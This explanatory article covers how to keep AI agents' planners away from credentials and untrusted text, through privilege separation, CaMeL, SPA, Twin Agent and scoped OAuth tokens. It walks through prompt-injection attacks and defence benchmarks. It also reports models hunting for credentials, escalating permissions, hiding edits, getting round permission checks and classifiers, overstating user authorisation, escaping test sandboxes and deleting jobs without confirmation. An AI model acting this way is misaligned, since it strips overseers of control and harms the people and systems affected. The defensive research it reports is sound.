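# Separating AI planning agents from the credentials that carry out their plans

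## Agents, their credentials and why the two are being separated

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that the model's output causes actions such as editing a file, sending a message or starting a server. Many of these actions need a credential, which is any secret that makes a service accept a request, such as a password, key or token. Developers have usually given the credentials to the same system that decides what to do, so anything that misdirects its decisions can also cause the credentials to be misused.

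Engineers have four main ways of keeping agents and credentials apart. Privilege separation splits a program so that the part exposed to untrusted material has little power of its own. Short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens limit what a credential can be used for and for how long. Capability-based security gives a program unforgeable references to particular resources instead of general permission. Brokered execution puts a separate service, the broker, between the agent and the credentials. The agent sends requests to the broker, which checks them and acts. These designs are appealing because their limits should hold however capable the agent is and however badly someone has directed it. But this assumes that the agent cannot find another credential, persuade whoever approves requests to allow one they should refuse, or break into the broker.

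### How an agent acts

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or contact a server on its own, so it does these things through tool calls. The software around the model sends it the user's request and a list of tools, with each tool's name, purpose and inputs. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a format that the software recognises. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation as text, and calls the model again on the longer conversation. This repeats until the model writes an answer with no tool call, or the software reaches a limit on time or cost.

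A developer at a software company might ask a coding agent to fix a bug, open a pull request (a proposal to merge the change into the shared code, which colleagues can review) and deploy the corrected program to a test server. The model issues a call for the bug report, and the software fetches it. The model then issues calls to search the code, view a file, replace some lines and run the tests. If a test fails, the software returns the error message as text and the model tries again. Once the tests pass, the model issues calls to upload its branch of the code, open the pull request and run the deployment command. The whole job may take dozens of calls, and the developer may not look at any of them until the end.

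The model only proposes actions, and other software carries them out. Only that software needs the credential, and only when it contacts the service. But nothing in the loop hides passwords from the model. If a command prints a settings file that contains a password, the password becomes part of what the model reads from then on.

### Where the credentials sit

Many services check little beyond the credential. If it is valid, the service carries out the request, whether the developer, the agent or a thief sent it.

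Agents have mostly got their credentials from the places where developers already kept them. Command-line programs look for keys in settings files in the user's home folder or in environment variables, which are named values that a program inherits from the program that started it. A coding agent that a developer launches on their own machine can inherit all of this without anyone deciding that it should. Some developers also write a key into the prompt, the opening text that tells the model its task, so that the model can copy the key into its requests. The prompt is the most exposed of these, because the model reads the key at every step and can repeat it in any output, and the key ends up in whatever logs the company keeps. Files and environment variables are only somewhat safer, because an agent that can run commands can usually print their contents.

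For the bug fix, a typical set of credentials looks like this:

| Credential | What the task needs from it | What it can often do besides |
|---|---|---|
| Source-control token | Read one project, upload a branch, open a pull request | Read and change every project the developer can reach, including the code that customers run |
| Cloud key | Put one program on the test server | Stop or delete other servers, live ones among them, and read stored files |
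| Database password | Load sample data for the tests | Read or erase customer records, if the tests share a database with the live service |
| Package-registry token | Download the company's private code libraries | Publish altered libraries that other programs then install |
| Messaging token | Tell the team that the fix is ready | Read private channels and write to colleagues in the developer's name |
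| Model-provider key | Pay for the model calls that run the agent | Run unrelated work at the company's expense |

The surplus permissions in the last column mostly come from convenience. Developers would rather give an agent a working token than work out which of its permissions the task needs, and some services offer no permission as narrow as the task. Companies have long tolerated the same surplus among employees, who seldom try everything their passwords allow. Agents are different because they act quickly, often with nobody watching, and read text by strangers as part of their work.

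### Why an agent exceeds its intended access

An agent may exceed the access its owner intended because it makes a mistake, because text from a third party misleads it, or because it continues its task past a limit it has noticed.

An agent can do damage simply by making a mistake. A coding agent might confuse two servers with similar names and deploy an untested fix to the live one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a developer's report on its tests of a new model, describes a real case of such an error. A researcher asked an earlier version of the model to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model did so in a way that took down every similar evaluation, despite specific warnings to be careful. It was pursuing only the assigned task, but its access let it shut down other users' evaluations too.

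Prompt injection occurs when an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction to follow. Agents are vulnerable because the developer's request, the bug report and the contents of every file reach the model as text in one conversation, and nothing in that text reliably shows which sentences come from the developer. If anyone can file a bug report with the company, a stranger can describe a real fault and add a sentence asking the agent to include the settings file in the pull request. If the model complies and the project is public, the stranger can read the company's secrets without ever having held a credential.

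Developers have made models much harder to mislead in this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results from 40 coding scenarios, in each of which an automated attacker had 200 attempts. With extended reasoning, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against the earlier Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. The attacker still succeeded against Opus 5 at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. An extra safeguard, which checks the results of tool calls before the model acts on them, reduced that to 4. Anthropic describes the test as deliberately permissive, since real attackers rarely know the set-up they are attacking and risk detection each time they try again. That is fair, but an agent that reads public bug reports all day gives many strangers one try each, and one success can expose everything the agent holds.

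The third reason is that an agent may knowingly bypass a restriction, without any outsider's involvement, because doing so makes the task easier to finish. This was mostly a theoretical worry until recently, but there is now a fair amount of evidence for it, much of it from Anthropic's monitoring of its own models.

### Models that went looking for credentials

The most direct evidence is in the Mythos Preview card, dated 7 April 2026. Anthropic found that earlier versions of the model had searched for credentials and tried to raise their own permissions on a number of occasions. In several cases they gained access to resources that the company had deliberately withheld, including credentials for messaging services, source control and Anthropic's own API. The coding agent described above carries the same kinds of credentials. Some of the attempts came after the model had received an explicit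 instruction from the surrounding software not to work around the obstacle.

Other incidents on the card make it hard to attribute all this behavior to confusion. An earlier version of the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then took steps to keep those edits out of the project's change history. In another case, a permission check stopped the model from starting a process with elevated permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate but tried to get around it anyway, and a second check stopped that attempt. When Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity during episodes of concealment, they found patterns associated with strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion.

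Several facts limit what can be concluded from this. Anthropic calls the behaviour reckless and links it to difficult tasks set by users, so the credentials were a means of finishing those tasks. All the severe incidents involved versions that predated some of the company's most effective training changes, and it saw no clear case of concealment in the final version. Even in the earlier versions, rule-breaking followed by concealment occurred in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. However, Anthropic's staff used these earlier versions extensively, and some outside pilot users also had access to them.

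Later models still occasionally try to get round restrictions. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Opus 5 caught attempts to get round safety classifiers (automatic filters) or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered, a rate Anthropic considers comparable to that of Claude Mythos 5. The model made these attempts to complete the user's task, not to pursue an independent goal. In one case, after an automatic check wrongly blocked a pull request, an intermediate version of the model tried to find out what had triggered the check so that it could avoid it. In another, after an evaluation service accidentally logged the model out, the model tried to get back in without valid login details and eventually found another way in that was still open. Anthropic also ran an automated review of about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of training and found some instances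 of the model working round a restriction to reach tools, credentials or information it was not supposed to have.

The pattern continued in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with two different sets of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around classifiers or faulty permission checks, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorised. It very rarely started subagents with their permission checks switched off. The rate was again below 0.01% of monitored outputs.

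Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described the model as much less likely than recent ones to act outside the boundaries it has been given. It also had the best scores to date on the company's automated audit, which runs a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic had widened its testing to include impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low". The company had raised it from "very low" in August after a run of incidents. The system card for Fable 5.2, released in November, has a separate section on escapes from sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to confine programs. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was still low.

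These percentages can't be used to infer a trend because they measure different things. One counts interactions that included concealment, another counts monitored outputs that included a workaround, and each covers only what the monitoring caught. A low rate can also still mean many cases if there are enough outputs. At one in ten thousand, the upper limit Anthropic gives, a million outputs would include a hundred cases.

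The incidents behind the August change occurred in tests of hacking ability, in which the model is told to break into something. After OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, Anthropic reviewed its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had reached the internet during exercises and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had a similar experience when it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned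 actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

Anthropic concluded in a later assessment that the models in the three earlier incidents kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given, and in some cases tried to halt it. They did not try to hide what they had done. Yet when researchers altered one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking for a cyberattack, but milder versions do occur outside cyberattack exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company judged the real-world impact minimal.

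### Two kinds of limit

A company that wants to keep its coding agent off the live server can train or instruct the agent not to access it, or ensure that the agent has no credential the server would accept.

Training and instructions rely on the model's own judgement. Each time, the model has to recognise the situation, read the rule as its author meant it, and comply. Two cases involving Opus 5 show that this can go wrong even when the model has read the rule and no outsider has misled it. A near-final version had instructions that ruled out a certain way of fetching web pages. In its private reasoning, it cited the rule and called it unambiguous, then persuaded itself that the rule did not cover the case at hand. It fetched the page and did not tell the user. In one of Anthropic's simulated audits, Opus 5 was reminded that any deletion needed fresh confirmation from the user. It quoted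 the reminder, decided that an earlier request to clean up counted as confirmation, and deleted 120 jobs.

Withholding access works differently because it doesn't depend on what the model concludes. Another snapshot of Opus 5 tried to run web searches from inside a sandbox, using a weakness much like one that Mythos Preview had exploited in some training environments. Anthropic noted that this sandbox did not have the weakness, and the request failed. Similarly, if the coding agent's only cloud key works just for the test server, a request to the live server fails whether it came from a mistake, a stranger's bug report or the agent's own persistence.

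This second kind of limit is only as good as the arrangement that enforces it, which can have faults. Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations and, as it reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. It found several sandboxes that staff had set up wrongly, and models had used the mistakes, though without compromising anything outside. An external tester also saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files beyond its environment, an incident that Anthropic rated as low in severity. Some access can't be withheld at all. The coding agent has to be able to change the code it is fixing, and a credential that lets it repair the program also lets it damage the program. For access of that sort, companies still rely heavily on training and instruction.

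## Privilege separation

Privilege separation means splitting a program into two parts with different rights. The larger part deals with input from outside and has no special rights. The smaller part holds the rights and carries out only a short list of requests from the larger part. Someone who takes over the larger part can make those requests but can't use the rights in any other way. In the coding agent, the larger part would be the model and the software that feeds it text. The smaller part would hold the cloud key and contact the test server.

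The idea rests on security work from the 1970s. In 1972 James Anderson wrote a planning study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to share a computer safely. He described a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach a file, device or other resource. It must be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

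Three years later, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed several design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every resource, much as Anderson had wanted. Economy of mechanism means keeping the protection simple and small. Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the rights the job requires.

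These principles explain why the rights go to the small part. Any large program has undiscovered bugs, so its designers should assume that someone will eventually take it over. A language model is an extreme case because nobody can analyse one completely, so whatever has to be reliable must be kept outside the model.

### How OpenSSH does it

OpenSSH is a widely used program for logging in to remote computers. Its server needs full control of the machine because it has to check passwords and start sessions for any user. It also has to exchange data with anyone who connects, before verifying who they are. In early versions the same process did both jobs, so a bug in the connection-handling code could give a stranger full control of the machine. Niels Provos, Markus Friedl and Peter Honeyman described a redesign in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003).

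The redesigned server uses two processes for each connection. A privileged process, the monitor, starts an unprivileged child and leaves the network traffic to it. The child runs under an account that owns nothing, and the operating system shows it an empty folder in place of the disk. It negotiates the encryption and interprets everything the visitor sends. When it needs something it has no right to do, it sends the monitor a request from a fixed list. Before login, the main requests are:

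- sign a piece of data with the server's private key, which proves to the visitor that they have reached the right machine;
- look up the account that goes with a username;
- check a password, or check that a login key belongs to the user.

The monitor tracks the stage of the login and refuses requests that don't belong to it. The child receives a signature but never the private key. After a successful login, the child passes the connection state to the monitor and exits. The monitor then starts a new child with the logged-in user's ordinary rights. The new child needs little from the monitor, mainly opening a terminal and renewing the encryption keys.

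An attacker who exploits a bug before login therefore controls a process that has no access to files and can make only a few kinds of request. An attacker who exploits one after login gains only the rights they logged in with. Provos and colleagues found that about two thirds of the code ran without special privileges. The remaining third was still more than anyone could verify to Anderson's standard, but it no longer handled raw traffic from strangers. The design also limited the damage from vulnerabilities in earlier versions of OpenSSH, including some that nobody knew about when the three built it. This protection against unknown flaws is the main reason to use the design for agents, since nobody can list in advance all the ways a model might go wrong.

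OpenSSH's requests are easy to check because each has one fixed meaning. Agents fit this pattern less well. If the privileged part uses the cloud key to run any command it receives, a misled agent can do as much harm as if it held the key itself. The split helps only if the agent is limited to requests as specific as "deploy this branch to the test server", and someone has to define those requests for each kind of job.

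### How it differs from related ideas

People often use "privilege separation" loosely for several other practices. Least privilege is a goal, and privilege separation is one way to move toward it. A company that gives its coding agent a token for one project instead of fifty is applying least privilege without splitting the agent into separate parts.

OpenSSH uses a simple sandbox for its unprivileged child, but a sandbox alone doesn't determine which program holds the credentials. If a coding agent's sandbox also contains the cloud key, the agent can use the key on any server that the network rules let it reach. Temporary elevation, as with the Unix command "sudo", gives a program extra rights for one operation and then removes them. During that operation, the program that reads untrusted input also has the power to act on it.

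Separation of duties is the rule that no single party should both propose and approve a sensitive operation. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the rule is centuries older than computing. OpenSSH's monitor checks only that a request is on the list and comes at the right stage, not whether it is a good idea, so it isn't an approver in this sense. Separation of duties also needs two independent parties, which is hard to ensure when both are agents. The same paper cites an industry analysis that found the rule fails when agents can route approvals through one another. Despite its name, the "separation of privilege" principle in Saltzer and Schroeder's list is closer to separation of duties than to OpenSSH's design, because it calls for a lock that needs two keys.

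### Keeping credentials or untrusted text from the planner

The planner is the part of an agent that decides which action to request next. Designers use privilege separation to keep the planner away from credentials and from untrusted text. A system can have either protection without the other.

Keeping credentials from a planning agent limits the damage it can do, whatever the cause, but doesn't stop it from making bad decisions. Suppose a company moves a coding agent's cloud key into a separate program that deploys to the test server on request. The agent can no longer leak the key, but a misleading bug report could still lead it to deploy a harmful version of the company's software. Keeping untrusted text from the agent only helps against prompt injection. If the agent keeps the key but never reads bug reports, a stranger can't mislead it, but it could still use the key on the wrong server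 or to work around a restriction.

The two approaches can also put the planner on opposite sides of the split. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes a design called Trinity, in which the planner reads untrusted documents and can propose actions but can't execute them. A separate worker executes the actions that a control layer has authorised, and receives only labelled extracts of the documents. Trinity's planner is the exposed half, like OpenSSH's child process. In the best-known designs for keeping untrusted text from the planner, the planner is the privileged half.

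### The Dual LLM pattern

The first widely discussed design of this second kind came from the software developer Simon Willison, whose *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) proposed using two language models. The privileged model takes instructions from the user and can call tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them and carries out the actions.

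The controller never shows the privileged model anything the quarantined model has written. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model then asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the result as VAR2. Finally, the privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, without having read any of the email. Willison allowed one exception, for answers the controller can check against a fixed list, such as whether a message is a complaint or an order.

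Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it was complicated to build and would make assistants less pleasant to use. It also had a gap, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, described two years later in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. Anyone who can write in the notes may be able to make it return a different address, and the assistant then sends the document to the wrong person. The pattern protected the control flow (which actions run and in what order) but not the data flow (the values those actions use).

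### An email task in CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues built a system called CaMeL to close this gap. It keeps the two models but has the privileged one write its whole plan in advance, as a program in a restricted form of Python. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user asking the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL would handle this request as follows.

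1. The privileged model receives the user's request and a list of tools. It reads nothing else.
2. It writes a program with three steps: fetch the last email, have the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and send a reminder to that address. The program already contains the subject and text of the reminder, since the model could write them from the request alone.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email, stores it in a variable and records where it came from.
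4. The interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model, which has to reply in the form of an email address. The interpreter stores the reply and records that it derives from the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the rule for that tool, which allows only trusted recipients. If the user's settings list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. If not, the user has to approve it.

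If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the quarantined model may well follow it, but it can return only an address. No step in the program forwards mail, and the email cannot add one. The instruction could still change which address the model returns, so the check in the last step matters. Debenedetti and colleagues call the records attached to each value "capabilities", although these are tags on data, not the unforgeable references of capability-based security.

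The interpreter makes all the calls, so it can hold the mailbox password where neither model can reach it. CaMeL can therefore isolate the planner from credentials as well as from untrusted text. But it still relies on the planner to interpret the request correctly. If the planner misreads the request and writes a program that emails the wrong colleague, the interpreter will run it as long as that colleague is on the trusted list.

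### Labels on data

CaMeL's last check is a form of information-flow control, in which software attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label along as the data moves. The label can record confidentiality, which is how secret the data is, and integrity, which is how far the system can trust it. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the rule in its classic form. Write C for a label's confidentiality and I for its integrity. Data may flow from a source s to a destination d only if

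C(s) ≤ C(d) and I(d) ≤ I(s).

The rule lets data flow only if the destination has clearance for data as secret as the source and the source is at least as trustworthy as the destination requires. A value that depends on several others takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity among them, so a summary of a private report and a public web page is both private and untrusted. If a payment tool requires a high-integrity account number, the rule blocks one that came from an emailed invoice.

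Labels also have to account for the data a program uses to make decisions. If a program pays a refund whenever an email contains a complaint, the payment depends on the email even though it includes none of the email's text. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's interpreter missed some dependencies of this kind, so a value could keep the label "public" even though it revealed a secret. CaMeL also restarts failed programs, and its label tracking did not cover the restart code. Over many restarts, that code could reveal an entire secret the agent was handling.

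Garby and colleagues responded with a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value has a label that every operation passes on. The same rules cover restarts. They used a computer to prove that changing data an observer isn't allowed to know doesn't change the probabilities of what that observer sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The theorem also covers integrity, limiting what untrusted data can influence. A planner can still make explicit exceptions.

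### Security and lost utility on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. Attackers have planted instructions in the material the agent's tools return. The scores include utility, which is the share of tasks the agent completes, and the share of attacks that succeed. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, against 84% for an undefended system.

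Later tests found a much larger penalty. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compared CaMeL with an undefended agent on the same model. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL on an AgentDojo set with 629 attack cases. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, first without its policy checks and then with them.

| Test | Set-up | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
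|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, banking only | CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| | CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |

The choice of model explains part of the gap. Hu and colleagues note that the original paper reported only about 35% for the model they used, and they also cut the number of retries from ten to three. The banking results are more informative because they separate the effect of planning in advance from the effect of checking labels. With the checks off, the planner still couldn't read untrusted text, and the system completed two thirds of its tasks. Turning the checks on reduced that share by nearly half. With only 16 tasks, each run three times, the exact figures are uncertain, but a second model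 gave much the same result.

Most of the security in that test also came from the fixed plan. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. For example, an attacker cannot get the agent to send money elsewhere if the user has only asked for a summary of recent transactions. The labels could add much security only in the other 47, where the plan contained a step that could serve the attacker.

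The most recent study, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), tested CaMeL with its policies off on five models, in a version of AgentDojo where one agent hands parts of the job to others. On average, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, but two older models accounted for most of the improvement. Without any defence, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't show immunity, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to their target. The strongest models lost less utility under CaMeL than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

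The remaining 0.2% all had the same cause. Each agent treated the agent above it as its user, so text from a web page or database could reach the next agent as part of a trusted instruction. In one demonstration, the affected agent could send email, and it sent job applicants' details to an outside address. After Peters-Gill and colleagues gave agents a separate channel for untrusted data, which the receiving planner can't read, no attack succeeded.

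### When an untrusted document decides the next step

Both designs have trouble when the right next step depends on the contents of an untrusted document. If there are only a few possibilities, the planner can prepare for each. The Dual LLM pattern lets the planner learn that a message is a complaint, and a CaMeL program can contain one branch for complaints and another for orders. But people often use an agent because they don't know what the job will involve. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures occurred because the planner had fixed the plan before seeing any data. Unlike an ordinary agent, CaMeL could not add a step after looking at a result.

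One response is to write much bigger plans. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner never sees the screen, so it has to prepare for pop-ups, missing buttons and failed clicks. Its plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each plan never ran. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. It also remained vulnerable to what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, in which misleading content on the screen makes the program take a branch the planner wrote for another situation.

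The difficulty is greatest when the document contains the instructions. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. In Garby and colleagues' test without policy checks, CaMeL's planner sometimes solved this task with a loop that could call any tool named in the file. The plan was fixed in advance, as the design requires, but it gave whoever wrote the file control over every tool.

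Labels can block this, but they also block the legitimate version of the task. Garby and colleagues let the planner make an exception by marking particular data as trustworthy, but only before any untrusted text arrives. Randori, an agent they built this way, completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without the exception, the attack fails, but the agent can't pay the real bill either, because a label records only where data came from and both bills have the same source.

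### SPA

Girrens and Wang designed SPA, published in August 2026, for agents that remember things between requests. Such an agent might read an invoice with a false account number on Monday, store the number in its memory, and use it to pay the invoice on Tuesday. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), Odersky, Zhao and colleagues had pointed out a related weakness in systems like CaMeL, which lose track of a value's label once the value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text.

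In SPA, the planner runs once for each request, before any tool does. It writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, have a quarantined model process some text, show something to the user, branch, and repeat. A checker works out the label of every value in the plan and rejects the whole plan if any tool call would break the flow rule. The planner doesn't get a second attempt, because repeated corrections might get an unsafe plan past the checker. SPA stores results with their labels. Later planners receive a description of each result, such as "details of the Acme invoice", but never its contents.

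SPA usually handles the hard case by refusing the plan. On AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, it completed 53.0% of tasks with label checking off and 29.0% with it on. The checker rejected about 53% of plans, typically because they passed the output of an untrusted tool to an action that required trusted input. Label checking also reduced successful attacks from 0.4% to zero in 949 attempts. The four attacks that succeeded without labels were all on one banking task, which involved following a file's instructions. A company might still accept losing almost half of the agent's completed tasks to prevent such attacks if the agent handles payments.

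SPA's memory worked fairly well. On a version of AgentDojo that spreads each task over several requests, with label checking on, SPA found and reused the stored result in 89.9% of the cases where one existed. Label checking lowered utility on this benchmark from 62.5% to 35.3%. The attack success rate was 0.2%, which included two runs where SPA had rejected the plan. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that these attacks were a weak test of memory, since they weren't designed to lie dormant until a later request. They suggest recovering some of the lost utility by labelling individual fields of a document, or by raising the trust level of particular data after an explicit check.

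### Twin Agent

In July 2026, Hu and colleagues instead let a little untrusted information through. Their Explore Agent reads everything, including untrusted text, but can't carry out privileged actions. Their Safe Agent carries out those actions without reading the untrusted text. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a short hint about what to do next, limited to 100 characters in the coding tests and 200 on AgentDojo. A separate model checks each hint and blocks any that look like an attack.

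This suits the coding agent from earlier much better than a fixed plan. Hu and colleagues took 232 real bugs from the coding benchmark SWE-bench and planted harmful instructions in the bug reports. An ordinary agent with GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs but also followed the planted instructions 97.0% of the time. When the part that could act received no information from the bug report, it fixed none of the bugs. Twin Agent fixed 62.5% and followed none of the planted instructions, at about twice the cost per bug. On AgentDojo, its average utility was 62.9%, one point above the undefended agent's, and 0.1% of attacks succeeded. On the messaging tasks, however, utility fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

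Those attacks weren't designed with Twin Agent in mind. Hu and colleagues also tested one that was, using the coding tasks. It gave them full control of the Explore Agent's hints, and the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). When they reran those 11 cases five times each, the attack failed every time, which suggests that chance played a large part. But an attacker who can file many bug reports could keep trying until one works.

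Twin Agent's protection assumes that, with current models, nobody can write a hint short enough to fit, harmless enough to pass the detector and persuasive enough to mislead the Safe Agent. Longer hints improved the agent's work but also made it easier to attack. CaMeL and SPA don't depend on the planner's resistance to persuasion, because untrusted text never reaches it. Twin Agent does, which makes it partly the same kind of limit as training and instructions. In the coding tests, the Safe Agent also read the project's files and the output of its own commands, so the split protected it against a stranger's bug report but not against anything a stranger had already put in the code.

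## Short-lived and narrowly scoped tokens

However a company splits up its coding agent, some part of the system still has to present a credential to the test server. That credential is less dangerous if it is a token rather than a permanent key. A permanent key usually works for anyone who has it, allows everything its owner may do, and lasts until someone cancels it. A token can carry limits on who may use it, what it allows, and how long it lasts, and the service that receives it enforces them.

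### What a token contains

Many tokens are short pieces of data with a digital signature. The login server that issues a token signs it, so a service can verify for itself that nobody has altered it. A token for deploying the bug fix might contain the following fields:

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Who issued the token | The company's login server |
| Subject | Whom the token is for | The developer, with the coding agent listed as acting for them |
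| Audience | Which service should accept it | The test server |
| Scope | Which operations it allows | Deploy one program |
| Expiry | When it stops working | 10:15 today |
| Key fingerprint | Which key the holder must have | A key that the agent's executor created |

The test server rejects the request if the token's signature is wrong, its audience is another service, its expiry time has passed or the operation falls outside its scope. Some tokens are random strings, so the service looks up the same details with the issuer.

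Many tokens lack the last field. These are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. In *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency NIST, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo point out that neither bearer tokens nor ordinary API keys prove who is using them.

Short life, narrow scope and binding to a holder's key are independent of one another. For example, a token that expires in ten minutes can still give full control of every server. Each property also stops a different misuse. If the deployment token ends up in a log and a stranger finds it the next day, it has expired and is useless whatever its scope. If the stranger finds it within a minute, it hasn't expired, but the stranger can't use it without the matching key. If a misleading bug report leads the agent to request the deletion of a live server, the token is fresh and the agent's software has the right key,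 so only the scope can stop the request.

Engineers developed many of these mechanisms to protect against theft. For agents, the deletion request is at least as important a risk, and two of the three properties do nothing to prevent it.

### How the agent gets its tokens

Most services issue tokens through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to their accounts without sharing their passwords. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes OAuth 2.0 and other internet standards as numbered documents called RFCs. The coding agent would usually get access to the company's source control as follows.

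1. The agent's software opens the developer's browser at the authorization server, which is the server that issues tokens, and lists the scopes it wants.
2. The developer logs in there and approves the request. The agent never handles the password.
3. The authorization server sends a one-time code back through the browser.
4. The agent's software trades the code for an access token. It often gets a refresh token too, which it can use later to obtain new access tokens without asking the developer again.
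5. The software sends the access token with each request to the source-control service.

Someone might intercept the code in the third step. To prevent them from using it, the software generates a secret at the start and sends the authorization server only a scrambled form of it. The software must send the original secret when it trades in the code.

The bug fix also involves other services, and the source-control token shouldn't work for them. Token exchange (RFC 8693) lets a program exchange one token for another that is for a different service or has a smaller scope. The new token can name both the developer and the agent, so the test server can log who acted and for whom. Passing on a weaker version of one's own authority is called attenuation. Token exchange allows attenuation but doesn't guarantee it, because the authorization server's rules determine how much the new token allows.

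Audience restriction (RFC 8707) limits where a token will work. When the agent's software requests a token, it names the service it will contact, and the authorization server writes that service into the token's audience field. Without this restriction, any service that receives the agent's token could reuse it elsewhere. For example, an attacker who took over the package registry could present the agent's token to the source-control service. An agent that contacts a dozen services in one job is exposed to this risk at each of them.

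DPoP (RFC 9449), a form of proof of possession, binds a token to its holder. The agent's software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each request, the software signs a small statement with the web address, the type of request, the time and a unique number. The service checks the signature against the fingerprint, so a thief who has copied the token but not the private key can't use it.

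DPoP works only if the authorization server and the service both support it. Posta notes in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* that GitHub's personal access tokens and the great majority of tokens for commercial web services lack this check. Posta works on a commercial gateway that competes with the approach, but the point about support is factual. DPoP also protects less if the private key is stored in the same folder as the token, because whatever exposes one will probably expose the other.

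### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. A tool's provider runs an MCP server, and the agent's software connects to it as a client. The current rules date from 28 July 2026. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Clients and servers that support it and communicate over the web should follow the OAuth-based rules. A tool that runs on the developer's machine should instead take its credentials from the environment, where the agent can often read them.

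The detailed requirements come from that document and from the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026).

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| The client names the server it wants a token for | Mandatory |
| The server rejects tokens meant for any other service | Mandatory |
| The server never passes the client's token on to another service | Mandatory |
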